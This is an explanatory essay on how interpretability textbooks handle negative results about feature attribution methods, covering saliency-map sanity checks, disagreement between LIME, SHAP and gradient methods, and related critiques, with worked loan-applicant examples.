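# How interpretability textbooks treat negative results on feature attribution

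## What are attribution methods, and how can one tell how a textbook treats their failures?

A feature attribution explains one of a machine-learning model's predictions by scoring how much each input, or feature, contributed to it. Suppose a bank's model takes an applicant's income, debt and age and returns a probability of approval. The average applicant gets 60%. Ana gets 30%, and the bank's software shows this feature attribution next to her file: income −18 percentage points, debt −12, age 0. Much of the appeal of these scores, and much of the trouble with them, comes from their resemblance to an itemised bill.

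Attribution methods compute scores after training, for a model that nobody designed to be readable, so the scores count as a post hoc explanation. The alternative is a model people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. Christoph Molnar makes this distinction in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, and adds that LIME and SHAP, the two best-known attribution methods, are themselves a kind of model on top of the original model. An attribution can therefore be wrong even when the prediction is right.

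### How the scores come about

The gradient method comes from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) began with a simple case in which the score for "dog" is a weighted sum of pixels, so the weights show which pixels matter. Close to any one image, a deep network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, whose weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. A single backward pass through the network computes all of them. Simonyan and colleagues took their absolute values (for colour images, the largest across the colour channels) and displayed them as a saliency map, which is brightest where a small change would move the score most. The name now covers any attribution for an image shown as a heat map over its pixels. For Ana, the same calculation would give the change in approval probability per extra dollar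 of income, per extra dollar of debt and per extra year of age.

Gradients go wrong as attributions where the model's output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input does, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit even though the output depends on nothing else. A rich applicant's income could get a score of zero for the same reason. The paper's remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up each feature's gradients along a straight line from a baseline input (for images, usually a black one) to the real input, then multiplies the sum by the difference between the feature's real and baseline values. The scores then add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, a property called completeness. Ana's scores have this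 property with the average applicant as the baseline: −18 − 12 + 0 = 30 − 60.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It needs no access to the inside of the model. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, weights each copy by its closeness to the original, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one with a handful of features. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. For a text, the copies have words missing, and for an image, they have patches greyed out. For a table like the bank's, the software draws new values for each column from a bell curve fitted to the training data. Someone must also choose a width, which sets how fast the weights fall with distance. In his chapter *LIME*, Molnar says he knows of no good way to choose it. He traces the default in the Python code to 0.75 times the square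 root of the number of columns, about 1.3 for the three-column loan table, and shows a case in which a different width turns a positive effect into a negative one.

The Shapley value is an older rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Players join a team one at a time, and each is credited with the amount the total gains when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. SLDS LMU's *Shapley Values for Local Explanations*, a set of lecture slides from a statistics group at LMU Munich, applies the rule to models. The features are the players, and the payout is the prediction minus the average prediction. A feature that has not yet joined takes its values from other people in the data, and the model's outputs are averaged over those values.

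If age never changes the output, the average output is 60 with none of Ana's details filled in. It is 50 with her income and other people's debts, 56 with her debt and other people's incomes, and 30 with both her own income and her own debt.

| Order of joining | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 50 − 60 = −10 | 30 − 50 = −20 |
| Debt, then income | 30 − 56 = −26 | 56 − 60 = −4 |
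| Average | −18 | −12 |

The low income alone lowers the score by 10 points, and the debt alone lowers it by 4. The other 16 points are lost only when the two occur together, and the rule assigns 8 to each. This even split is a convention about fairness and doesn't correspond to anything in the model.

For any number of features p, the score of feature j is a weighted sum over every set S of the other features, where v(S) is the payout when only the features in S have joined:

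φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Ten features can join in about 3.6 million orders, so in practice software estimates Shapley values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of such estimation methods, along with a proof that made it popular. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up feature effects, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once: the effects sum to the prediction (their version of completeness), an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows. They also found that LIME's regression returns Shapley values with one particular choice of weights.

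The proof holds only for a given way of removing features. The usual shortcut treats features as independent, so the software may query the model about unrealistic combinations, such as a twenty-year-old with a pensioner's debts. Completeness also allows more than one attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs start at 0, and the first ends at 1 and the second at 3. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change to the first input, while the Shapley rule attributes half to each. Both results satisfy completeness, and the paper calls a preference between them "somewhat subjective".

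### What people want from the scores

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people in about thirty organisations. Feature scores were the most common kind of explanation in use, and Shapley values were the most common kind of score. The people reading the scores were mostly the engineers who had built the model, and they used them for debugging. The classic example comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, whose text classifier told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", which no accuracy figure would have revealed.

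Detecting bias is similar to debugging. An auditor wants to know whether the loan model uses age or a proxy for it, and a score of 0 seems to show that it doesn't. One firm in the interviews that serves lenders has risk analysts review Shapley values before launch to check that the model relies on the features a person would use.

Ana herself wants advice on what to change, which is called recourse. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) defines recourse through changes that are within a person's reach and improve the decision enough to matter to them. Ana cannot double her income in a reasonable time or become younger, so those changes would not count. The Shapley calculation compared Ana with other applicants, not with herself on a slightly better salary, so "income −18" should not be read as advice to earn more.

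In practice people read the ranking and the signs more than the sizes. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information they got, and 19 said something similar about the direction of each effect. All but one thought that raw values from different methods could not be compared. Organisations sometimes check the arithmetic instead. Bhatt and colleagues describe a loan-repayment model whose attribution scores go to loan officers and are judged by completeness. Exact Shapley values satisfy completeness by construction, so meeting that standard does not show that they answer the officer's question.

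### What counts as a negative result

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, separate two kinds of negative result in machine learning. In one, a new method fails to beat existing ones. In the other, an established method does worse than expected or is shown to fail in a specific way. Only the second kind matters for textbooks on attribution, and it needs some adapting, because Karl and colleagues measure failure by predictive performance and explanations have no comparable measure. As Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, nobody knows the true explanation of a prediction, so one cannot simply count errors.

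Researchers must test attribution methods indirectly, by finding something that any decent explanation should do and checking whether the method does it. A negative result is a finding that a method fails a test it was expected to pass, or a proof that it cannot do a stated task. Useful negative results are specific. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) asks for a clearly stated hypothesis and careful controls, and values results that show under which conditions a method is reliable and under which it is not. The claim that "saliency maps are sometimes misleading" would not meet this standard because it doesn't specify when they mislead.

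Four families of results meet that definition and bear directly on the methods above:

- Sanity checks, from October 2018. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after.
- Adversarial fooling, from November 2019, when Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how the builder of a biased model can hide the bias from both methods.
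- Disagreement, from February 2022. Krishna and colleagues named the problem and measured it, though they acknowledge that Neely and colleagues had already found low agreement between methods.
- Impossibility theorems, from May 2022, with the proof by Fokkema and colleagues that no method can always offer recourse and also stay stable under small changes of input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, followed in December with a result aimed at complete methods such as SHAP.

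### Grading and dating a textbook

Almost every author of a book on interpretability can point to a paragraph on limitations, so asking whether a book "mentions" these results separates very little. What differs is how much a student could do after reading the passage. A four-step scale captures most of that:

| Step | Test |
|---|---|
| Absent | The text teaches the method, and no sentence in it states the result. |
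| Caveat | The text states the limitation, but a reader could not tell from it how the failure comes about. |
| Explained result | A reader could tell a colleague what the researchers tested or proved, and what went wrong. |
| Central lesson | The failure is the point of a section, and the reader learns its mechanism and what to do differently. |

Near the end of his *LIME* chapter, Molnar gives a clear caveat in two sentences. He says that a data scientist can manipulate LIME to hide biases, which makes its explanations harder to trust, but he doesn't explain how the manipulation works. His chapter *Saliency Maps* goes further with the sanity checks. He explains what the test was for, which methods passed or failed, and why a failing map resembles the output of a plain edge detector. This is an explained result, though a thin one, because he doesn't mention the random weights. The lecture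 on LIME's pitfalls by SLDS LMU is a good example of the top step. The lecturers explain that a wide neighbourhood includes distant points, while a narrow one risks fitting noise. They then offer a distance measure that avoids the choice and discuss its drawback.

Each text gets a separate grade for each family of results. A book gets no grade on the sanity checks if it never teaches saliency maps or was published before those results. A result that appears only in the bibliography counts as absent. Careful readers are most likely to disagree about whether a text explains a result or only gives a caveat.

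The lag for a printed book is the time from a result's first public version, usually a preprint, to the publication of the first edition that discusses it. Slack and colleagues posted their result in November 2019 and presented it at a conference in February 2020, so the lag is counted from November. The publisher dates the second edition of Masís's *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python* (2023) to October 2023, almost four years after Slack and colleagues' preprint but only ten months after the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues. Publishers stop making changes to a printed book some time before it goes on sale, so a short lag means little.

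Web books are harder to date because their authors can revise them at any time. *Limitations of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2020) prints a full date, 5 October 2020. Molnar's *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP* (2023) has a 2023 copyright line, the words "2025, First Edition" and a code identifying one saved state of the files, all on the same page. The copyright year can't be used to date a passage that may have been added two years later. The relevant date for a passage in a web book is therefore that of the earliest dated version known to contain it, whether an archived copy, a saved revision or a numbered edition. If only the current version is available, its date gives an upper limit on the lag. The lag can't be calculated for undated lecture slides.

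The books and courses compared here are a chosen sample, so the counts describe only those texts. They cannot be used to estimate what share of all interpretability teaching handles a result well or badly.

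## What did the sanity checks for saliency maps find, and does the finding stand?

A saliency map that highlights the bird in a photograph is weak evidence of what the network has learned, however convincing it looks. The bird is also the most conspicuous thing in the photograph, so software with no access to the network could have found it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues introduced two tests for this problem. Each test destroys what a network has learned and compares the maps from before and after. If the two maps look alike, the first cannot have depended much on what the network had learned.

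### The two tests

The first test randomises the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and recomputed the map. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged, which shows which layers a map depends on.

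For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a seven might be labelled a two, and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network could only memorise these labels, so it did no better than guessing on new images. If its maps match those for a properly trained network, the maps cannot explain how images relate to labels. The paper gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where a map that stayed the same after the shuffle could not explain the diagnosis.

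The team mainly used Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and randomised the network in 17 steps. They also used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing). The label test covers only the small networks, so it provides less evidence than the test that randomised the network.

The paper measures how alike two maps are in four ways. Two are rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels from least to most important, once with the plus and minus signs and once without. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. To calibrate the measures, the paper compares pure noise with the maps of 50 images and reports scores close to zero on all four.

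The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM produces a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer (convolutional layers scan the image with small filters). Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. Adebayo and colleagues report that neither method's maps changed, however much of the network they randomised. They also show two virtually indistinguishable Guided Backpropagation maps of a child's X-ray, one from a network trained to estimate age from bones and one from the same network with random weights.

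"No change" is too strong. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report in a footnote to *When Explanations Lie* that they confirmed a bug in the original code. The bug kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical even after the early layers had been randomized. With the bug fixed, the maps still don't change when only the last layers are randomized, but they do change once the randomization reaches earlier layers. Guided Backpropagation therefore still fails the check, but the X-ray pair is not a reliable illustration of the failure.

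Integrated Gradients and a simpler related method, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, gave mixed results. The bird's outline stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation. The rank correlation also stayed high when the signs of the scores were ignored, but with signs included it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline comes from multiplying by the pixel values. In an MNIST image, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are always zero and the digit shows up even if the gradient is random.

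Some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation, look strikingly like the output of an edge detector. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness using a fixed formula, with no training and no network, so its output cannot explain any model. A crisp outline of the object in an image is therefore not enough reason to trust a saliency map.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also shows how edges can appear in a map without any learning. In a network with a single 3 × 3 filter that sums only the positive responses, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel gave a positive response. The pattern of positive responses is the same across a patch of plain sky, so the gradient is too. At the edge of a wing the pattern changes, and the map shows a line there for almost any filter.

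### Why Guided Backpropagation fails

Guided Backpropagation is the gradient method with one change. Most image networks contain ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number and turn a negative one into zero. An ordinary gradient computation works backwards from the output and blocks the signal at every ReLU that output zero. Guided Backpropagation also sets every negative value in the backward signal to zero. Its maps are much cleaner than plain gradient maps.

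Five months before the sanity checks appeared, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that in a simple network with enough random filters, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is meant to explain.

A toy case shows why. Take an image patch with the values (1, 0) and four filters that respond to it, two of them (1, 1) and two (1, −1). Suppose the layer above multiplies the first pair by +1 and −2, and the second pair by +1 and −1. The gradient adds everything up and comes to (−1, −1), which looks nothing like the patch. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative multipliers and leaves (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness. In general, for a patch y, filters wᵢ and multipliers vᵢ, the map is proportional to

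Σ max(vᵢ, 0) wᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ · y > 0.

All the filters in that sum lean towards the patch, and with enough of them their differences average out.

Trained networks complicate this, because early layers learn to respond to edges and discard flat regions, so the map shows a filtered version of the image. But Nie and colleagues found that the filtering is nearly the same for every class. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, changing the class altered the plain gradient's map far more than the Guided Backpropagation map. They also made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16, a standard image network, classified it as a busby (a tall fur hat). This changed the gradient map a good deal but hardly affected the Guided Backpropagation map. Randomizing the weights in the top layers also left the Guided Backpropagation map almost unchanged, while randomizing those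 in the first layer blurred it, which fits the corrected version of the sanity check.

Other popular methods have the same problem. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of each layer in turn, down to the pixels. A common variant passes on only positive contributions, so each step multiplies the scores by a table of non-negative numbers. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, multiplying by many such tables makes every starting point converge to the same direction. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each step passes two thirds of a neuron's score to its counterpart in the next layer and one third to the other neuron. If "cat" starts as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), after three steps they are (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), and the difference keeps shrinking.

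Sixt and colleagues tested their theory on 200 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper network. When they asked for the explanation of a random class instead of the correct one, the affected methods returned nearly identical maps, with a structural similarity (SSIM) very close to 1. Other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, was the only method with modified backward rules that passed. Positive and negative contributions can affect each other in DeepLIFT, and when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed as their theory predicted. That experiment is the best evidence that they found why the LRP family fails. Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason, which Nie and colleagues had already described.

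According to Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, these modified backpropagation methods all discard negative terms, which pulls the map towards the input at every layer. Random weights don't disturb that pull, but when Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the top layers to zero, the maps lost much of their content. The maps therefore do depend somewhat on the top layers, even though they barely change when those layers are randomized. Zheng and colleagues recommend reading the maps as a picture of the information that reaches the decision. That may be a good use for them, but it gives up the claim that each pixel's value measures its contribution to the prediction.

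### Changes that should leave a map alone

The sanity checks alter the network and test whether the saliency map changes. Researchers can also keep the network's behaviour the same and check whether the map changes when it shouldn't.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) shows that shifting every input by a constant can change some saliency methods' attributions even when the model's decision stays the same. For example, a neuron that multiplies its input by 2 and adds nothing turns an input of 0.5 into 1. If we subtract 1 from every input and have the neuron add 2 to compensate, the input becomes −0.5 and the output is still 1. The gradient is 2 in both versions, but gradient times input goes from 1 to −1.

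The experiment compared two versions of a digit classifier, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. The maps from plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet (a method that estimates which part of the input carries signal) did not change between versions. The maps from gradient times input and LRP did. Integrated Gradients maps changed if the baseline was an image of zeros, but not if it was a black image, because the pixel value for black shifts with the range. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the input, gave maps that changed only if those of the underlying method did.

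A checkerboard shift did more damage. When Kindermans and colleagues added the pattern to every image and compensated for it inside the network, it appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps with either baseline. Of the methods that use a reference point, only Deep Taylor Decomposition (a relative of LRP) remained reliable, and only with a reference from PatternAttribution, which several of the same researchers had devised.

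| Method | Top layers randomised (map should change) | Constant shift of the inputs (map should not change) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | No change |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changes | No change |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Depends on the baseline and the shift |
| Gradient times input | Signs change, outline remains | Changes |

Guided Backpropagation does well on one check and badly on the other, so "passed a sanity check" means little unless readers know which check. For Integrated Gradients, the practical lesson is to report the baseline along with the map.

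Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and altered the image. They call an interpretation fragile if someone can find a second image that looks the same to a person and gets the same label, but has a substantially different map. Their attack adjusts the pixels in up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that changes the map most. It keeps each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value and discards any result that changes the label. One version lowers the importance of the pixels that ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass, and a third raises the importance of a region the attacker chooses. On ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the attacks produced very different maps for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. All three methods do respond to random weights.

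Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the shape of the network's function, which consists of many roughly flat pieces that meet at sharp angles. A small change to the input can cross from one piece to the next, where the gradient really is different. A gradient map that changes at that point still shows the gradient correctly, so the maps are not obviously at fault. But the fragility does undermine the practice of treating the map as the reason for the prediction, for example by taking a biopsy where it is brightest.

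### The replies

The first serious objection is to the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one could both produce a map of the digit, and both maps could be right. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) treats this as confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses. The paper describes tasks in which the correct map is known. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks the Guided Backpropagation maps did differ between trained and random networks, and in the paired pictures they highlighted the object that determined the label.

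Yona and Greenfeld's result corrects the common overstatement that Guided Backpropagation has nothing to do with the model, but it doesn't refute the original result. A network trained to distinguish espresso from ice cream in images that also contain a baboon can learn to filter out the baboon in its early layers, and Guided Backpropagation does depend on those layers. Yona and Greenfeld compare maps from different networks, not maps for two classes in one network, which is where Nie and Sixt found the failure. They also accept that an explanation should depend on the model. Their larger complaint is that a method can pass the sanity checks so easily that passing means little.

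Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB measures how far two maps vary together, σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each varies on its own, and C is a small constant. For two unrelated noise maps σ_AB is about zero, so the similarity is close to zero and the method appears to pass brilliantly. A program that drew random dots and called them an explanation would get a top score. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may account for part of their good result.

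Their other objection is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so a correct map leaves it dark before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to survive. If one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, then by their theorem the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more than the stronger one after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs stayed closely related to the old ones, so a good map *should* have stayed similar.

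They also point to a conflict with a different kind of test, which blurs the highest-scoring parts of an image and measures how far the prediction falls. On that test, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients. Most of them had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in this, but their point about noise is arithmetic and doesn't depend on who makes it. They conclude that randomisation can show whether the weights affect a map at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. They also cite 2018 work by Sundararajan and Taly, in which Integrated Gradients passes the layer-by-layer test when the attributions keep their signs.

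None of this answers the most damaging result against Guided Backpropagation and positive-only LRP, which is that their maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly the same in a single trained network. Showing this requires no randomisation. A method with this flaw can still score well on the blurring test. Zheng and colleagues point out that the high-scoring pixels are those that feed many active neurons, so removing them disrupts the decision anyway. They also dispute the explanation based on strong signals, since they got much the same maps from the upper layers when they kept only the weakest tenth of the active neurons.

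*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* by Tomsett and colleagues (2020), which has a confusingly similar title, sometimes comes up in this argument. It tests the metrics that researchers use to score saliency maps, not the maps themselves, so it is not a reply to Adebayo and colleagues. If anything, it is a reason for caution about the blurring test, which is such a metric.

Hedström and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test by averaging its results over noisy copies of each input to make the results more stable, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations. Averaging should reduce the advantage that noisy methods have. It cannot help with lower layers or skip connections that stay in place, because those make the maps similar for a legitimate reason.

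### What a teacher can say now

Researchers still use the test, mostly as a quick check on new methods. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares maps from a trained network with maps from a fully random one on 100 ImageNet images, because its method produces maps that can look like the output of an edge detector. The correlation was 0.28, and the selected regions overlapped by only 4%. The criticism applies least to this kind of check, because it needs only a yes-or-no answer and randomises every layer, so no trained lower layers remain to keep the maps alike.

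*GNN-VIEW* (2026) adds a baseline that the original sanity checks lacked, the similarity between maps from different randomised models. It applies Integrated Gradients to a weather-forecasting model and randomises the weights with five different seeds. The random models' maps always resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's maps. The maps also did not look like the input fields, so Integrated Gradients does not always reproduce the outlines in its input as it does with photographs.

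*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the flaws of top-down randomisation but still applies it, to the last three layers only, and describes the version with the least similar maps as performing "best". That is close to the ranking that Binder and colleagues advise against.

The usual teaching, for instance in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), is that any explanation method must pass the sanity checks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that passing isn't enough, since a method can pass and still be useless for the task at hand. Both statements are sound, provided the randomisation changes what the network computes. If a skip connection keeps the output almost the same, an unchanged map isn't a failure.

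A teacher can safely say that Guided Backpropagation and positive-only LRP give nearly the same map for different classes on standard image networks, that randomizing the weights in the top layers hardly changes those maps, and that a good-looking map is not evidence of a good explanation. It is wrong to say that saliency maps in general fail the sanity checks, because gradients and Grad-CAM passed. It is also wrong to say that Integrated Gradients fails, unless the teacher adds that this applies when the signs of the attributions are ignored. To demonstrate the problem in class, students can take a photograph of a cat and a dog, compute a Guided Backpropagation map for each animal, and try to tell which map is which.

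## How often do explanation methods disagree about the same prediction?

Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 said they almost always run several attribution methods on the same prediction and compare the results, and 21 said they had often run into conflicting explanations. The interviewees worked for three American companies in technology and finance, and the team recruited them by emailing explainable machine-learning groups and mailing lists, so they are heavy users of these tools. These numbers come from the revised version of the 2022 paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

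Interviewees counted different top features and different signs as conflicts, and 18 also counted a different order among the top features. Sixteen compared the order of particular pairs, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures of disagreement.

### Six ways to count

Suppose the bank's table also has a postcode column. One explainer's top three features for Ana are income, debt and age, in that order, while another's are debt, income and postcode. Both give income a negative score, but the first gives debt a negative score and the second gives it a positive one.

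| Measure | What it counts | Score for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that match in both rank and sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both explainers put in the same order | 4/6 |
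| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient, from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order) | 0.6 |

The first four use only the top k features, where k is 3 in this example. For instance, feature agreement is |A ∩ B| / k, where A and B are the two sets of top features. The last two use any set of features the reader cares about, which in this example is all four.

The same two lists can therefore look very different or fairly similar, depending on the measure. Rank agreement is strict, because swapping first and second place lowers the score as much as dropping both features. A softer version in the paper's appendix gives partial credit for near misses, and Ana's lists would score 0.44 on it. Feature agreement is lenient when there are few features. Two top-three lists drawn from four features always share at least two, so Ana's 2/3 is the lowest possible score.

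### What the measurements found

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that uses LIME's regression with Shapley weights) and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Two of their four datasets were tables, one was news articles and one was photographs. The first table, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features and labels them by a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. The second, German Credit, describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. For the tables, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted tree model and a neural network. For the news articles, they used an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, and for the photographs, ResNet-18. They checked that drawing more samples would hardly change the scores, so sampling noise is probably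 not the main cause of the disagreements.

For the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants, meaning the two methods tended to rank features in opposite orders. Feature agreement looked better, but the comparison used the top five of seven features, so two unrelated rankings would score 0.71 on average. The paper classifies a score under 0.75 as non-trivial disagreement, so a pair of methods can avoid that classification with a score barely above chance.

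On the news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of each image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. A teacher who quotes one rate of disagreement has to say which data, measure and pair of methods it comes from.

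Agreement between methods also depends on the type of model. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared methods on five text datasets using Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.27, which means that two methods put about 63% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On one set of film-review sentences, the tau between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for an LSTM but 0.05 for DistilBERT, a small version of a more complex type of language model called a Transformer.

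Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1*, found milder disagreement in models that predict severe weather and freezing road surfaces. On average, two methods shared six of their top ten features (a feature agreement of 0.6) but gave only two or three of them the same rank (a rank agreement of 0.2 to 0.3). Curves showing how the prediction changes with one feature agreed well wherever the data were dense enough. The study covers explanations of whole models as well as single predictions, so its numbers aren't exactly comparable with the others, but they suggest that a shortlist of features is more trustworthy than its order.

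### What people do about a conflict

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts for COMPAS defendants and said which explanation they would rely on.

Participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of the pairs. The researchers picked the examples, so this figure doesn't estimate how often methods conflict. It's also unclear how they picked them, because the main text describes choosing cases with high disagreement, while an appendix describes choosing the defendant with the highest rank correlation for each pair, which would give the cases with the least disagreement.

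People picked KernelSHAP in two thirds of the conflicts and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of the time they preferred a method for its theory or publication date, often without mentioning the chart in front of them. Another third of the time they chose the explanation that matched their intuition, and in 23% of cases they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition is worrying because a reader who wanted an intuitive answer could have rejected LIME's result about the message headers.

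The paper reports that 86% of participants use ad hoc rules or don't know how to resolve conflicts, which is 12 people out of 14. Nineteen participants answered questions about their own work, and 14 of them said they ran into disagreements. Of those 14, seven relied on personal rules, such as a favourite method or good documentation, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation is to the model.

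### Why correct calculations disagree

Two of the researchers behind that study soon offered an account of the causes. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the black box around one input. Each method returns the weights of

g* = the g that minimises E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Z.

Here f is the black box, x₀ is the input, ξ is a random alteration of it, and ℓ is a loss that measures how badly the linear model g matches f. The distribution Z defines the neighbourhood, and the methods differ in Z and ℓ. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, and the plain gradient is the limit as that noise goes to zero. Integrated Gradients scales the whole input down towards zero. LIME and KernelSHAP switch off random sets of features, and Occlusion switches off one at a time. The gradient methods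 match the slopes of f and g, while LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion match their outputs.

Explanation methods disagree even about a linear model. Suppose a second bank computes its score as 0.5 × income − 2 × debt, with both in thousands of dollars. Ana has an income of 40 and a debt of 5, while the average applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 2.

| Method | Income | Debt | Question it answers |
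|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +0.5 | −2 | What would another $1,000 do to the score? |
| Gradient times input | +20 | −10 | What does each amount add, compared with zero? |
| SHAP, with the average applicant as baseline | −5 | −6 | What separates Ana from the average applicant? |

All the numbers are right. Income ranks first in the middle row and second in the others, and its sign is negative only in the last row. Both signs are correct because more income would raise Ana's score, but her income is below average. One interviewee called it "a clear disagreement" when bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. One of the methods may well have been wrong, but we can't tell from the signs alone.

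Han and colleagues found that on a linear model with continuous inputs, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights, while gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion return the weights multiplied by the inputs. This fits the COMPAS results, where the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different groups did not agree.

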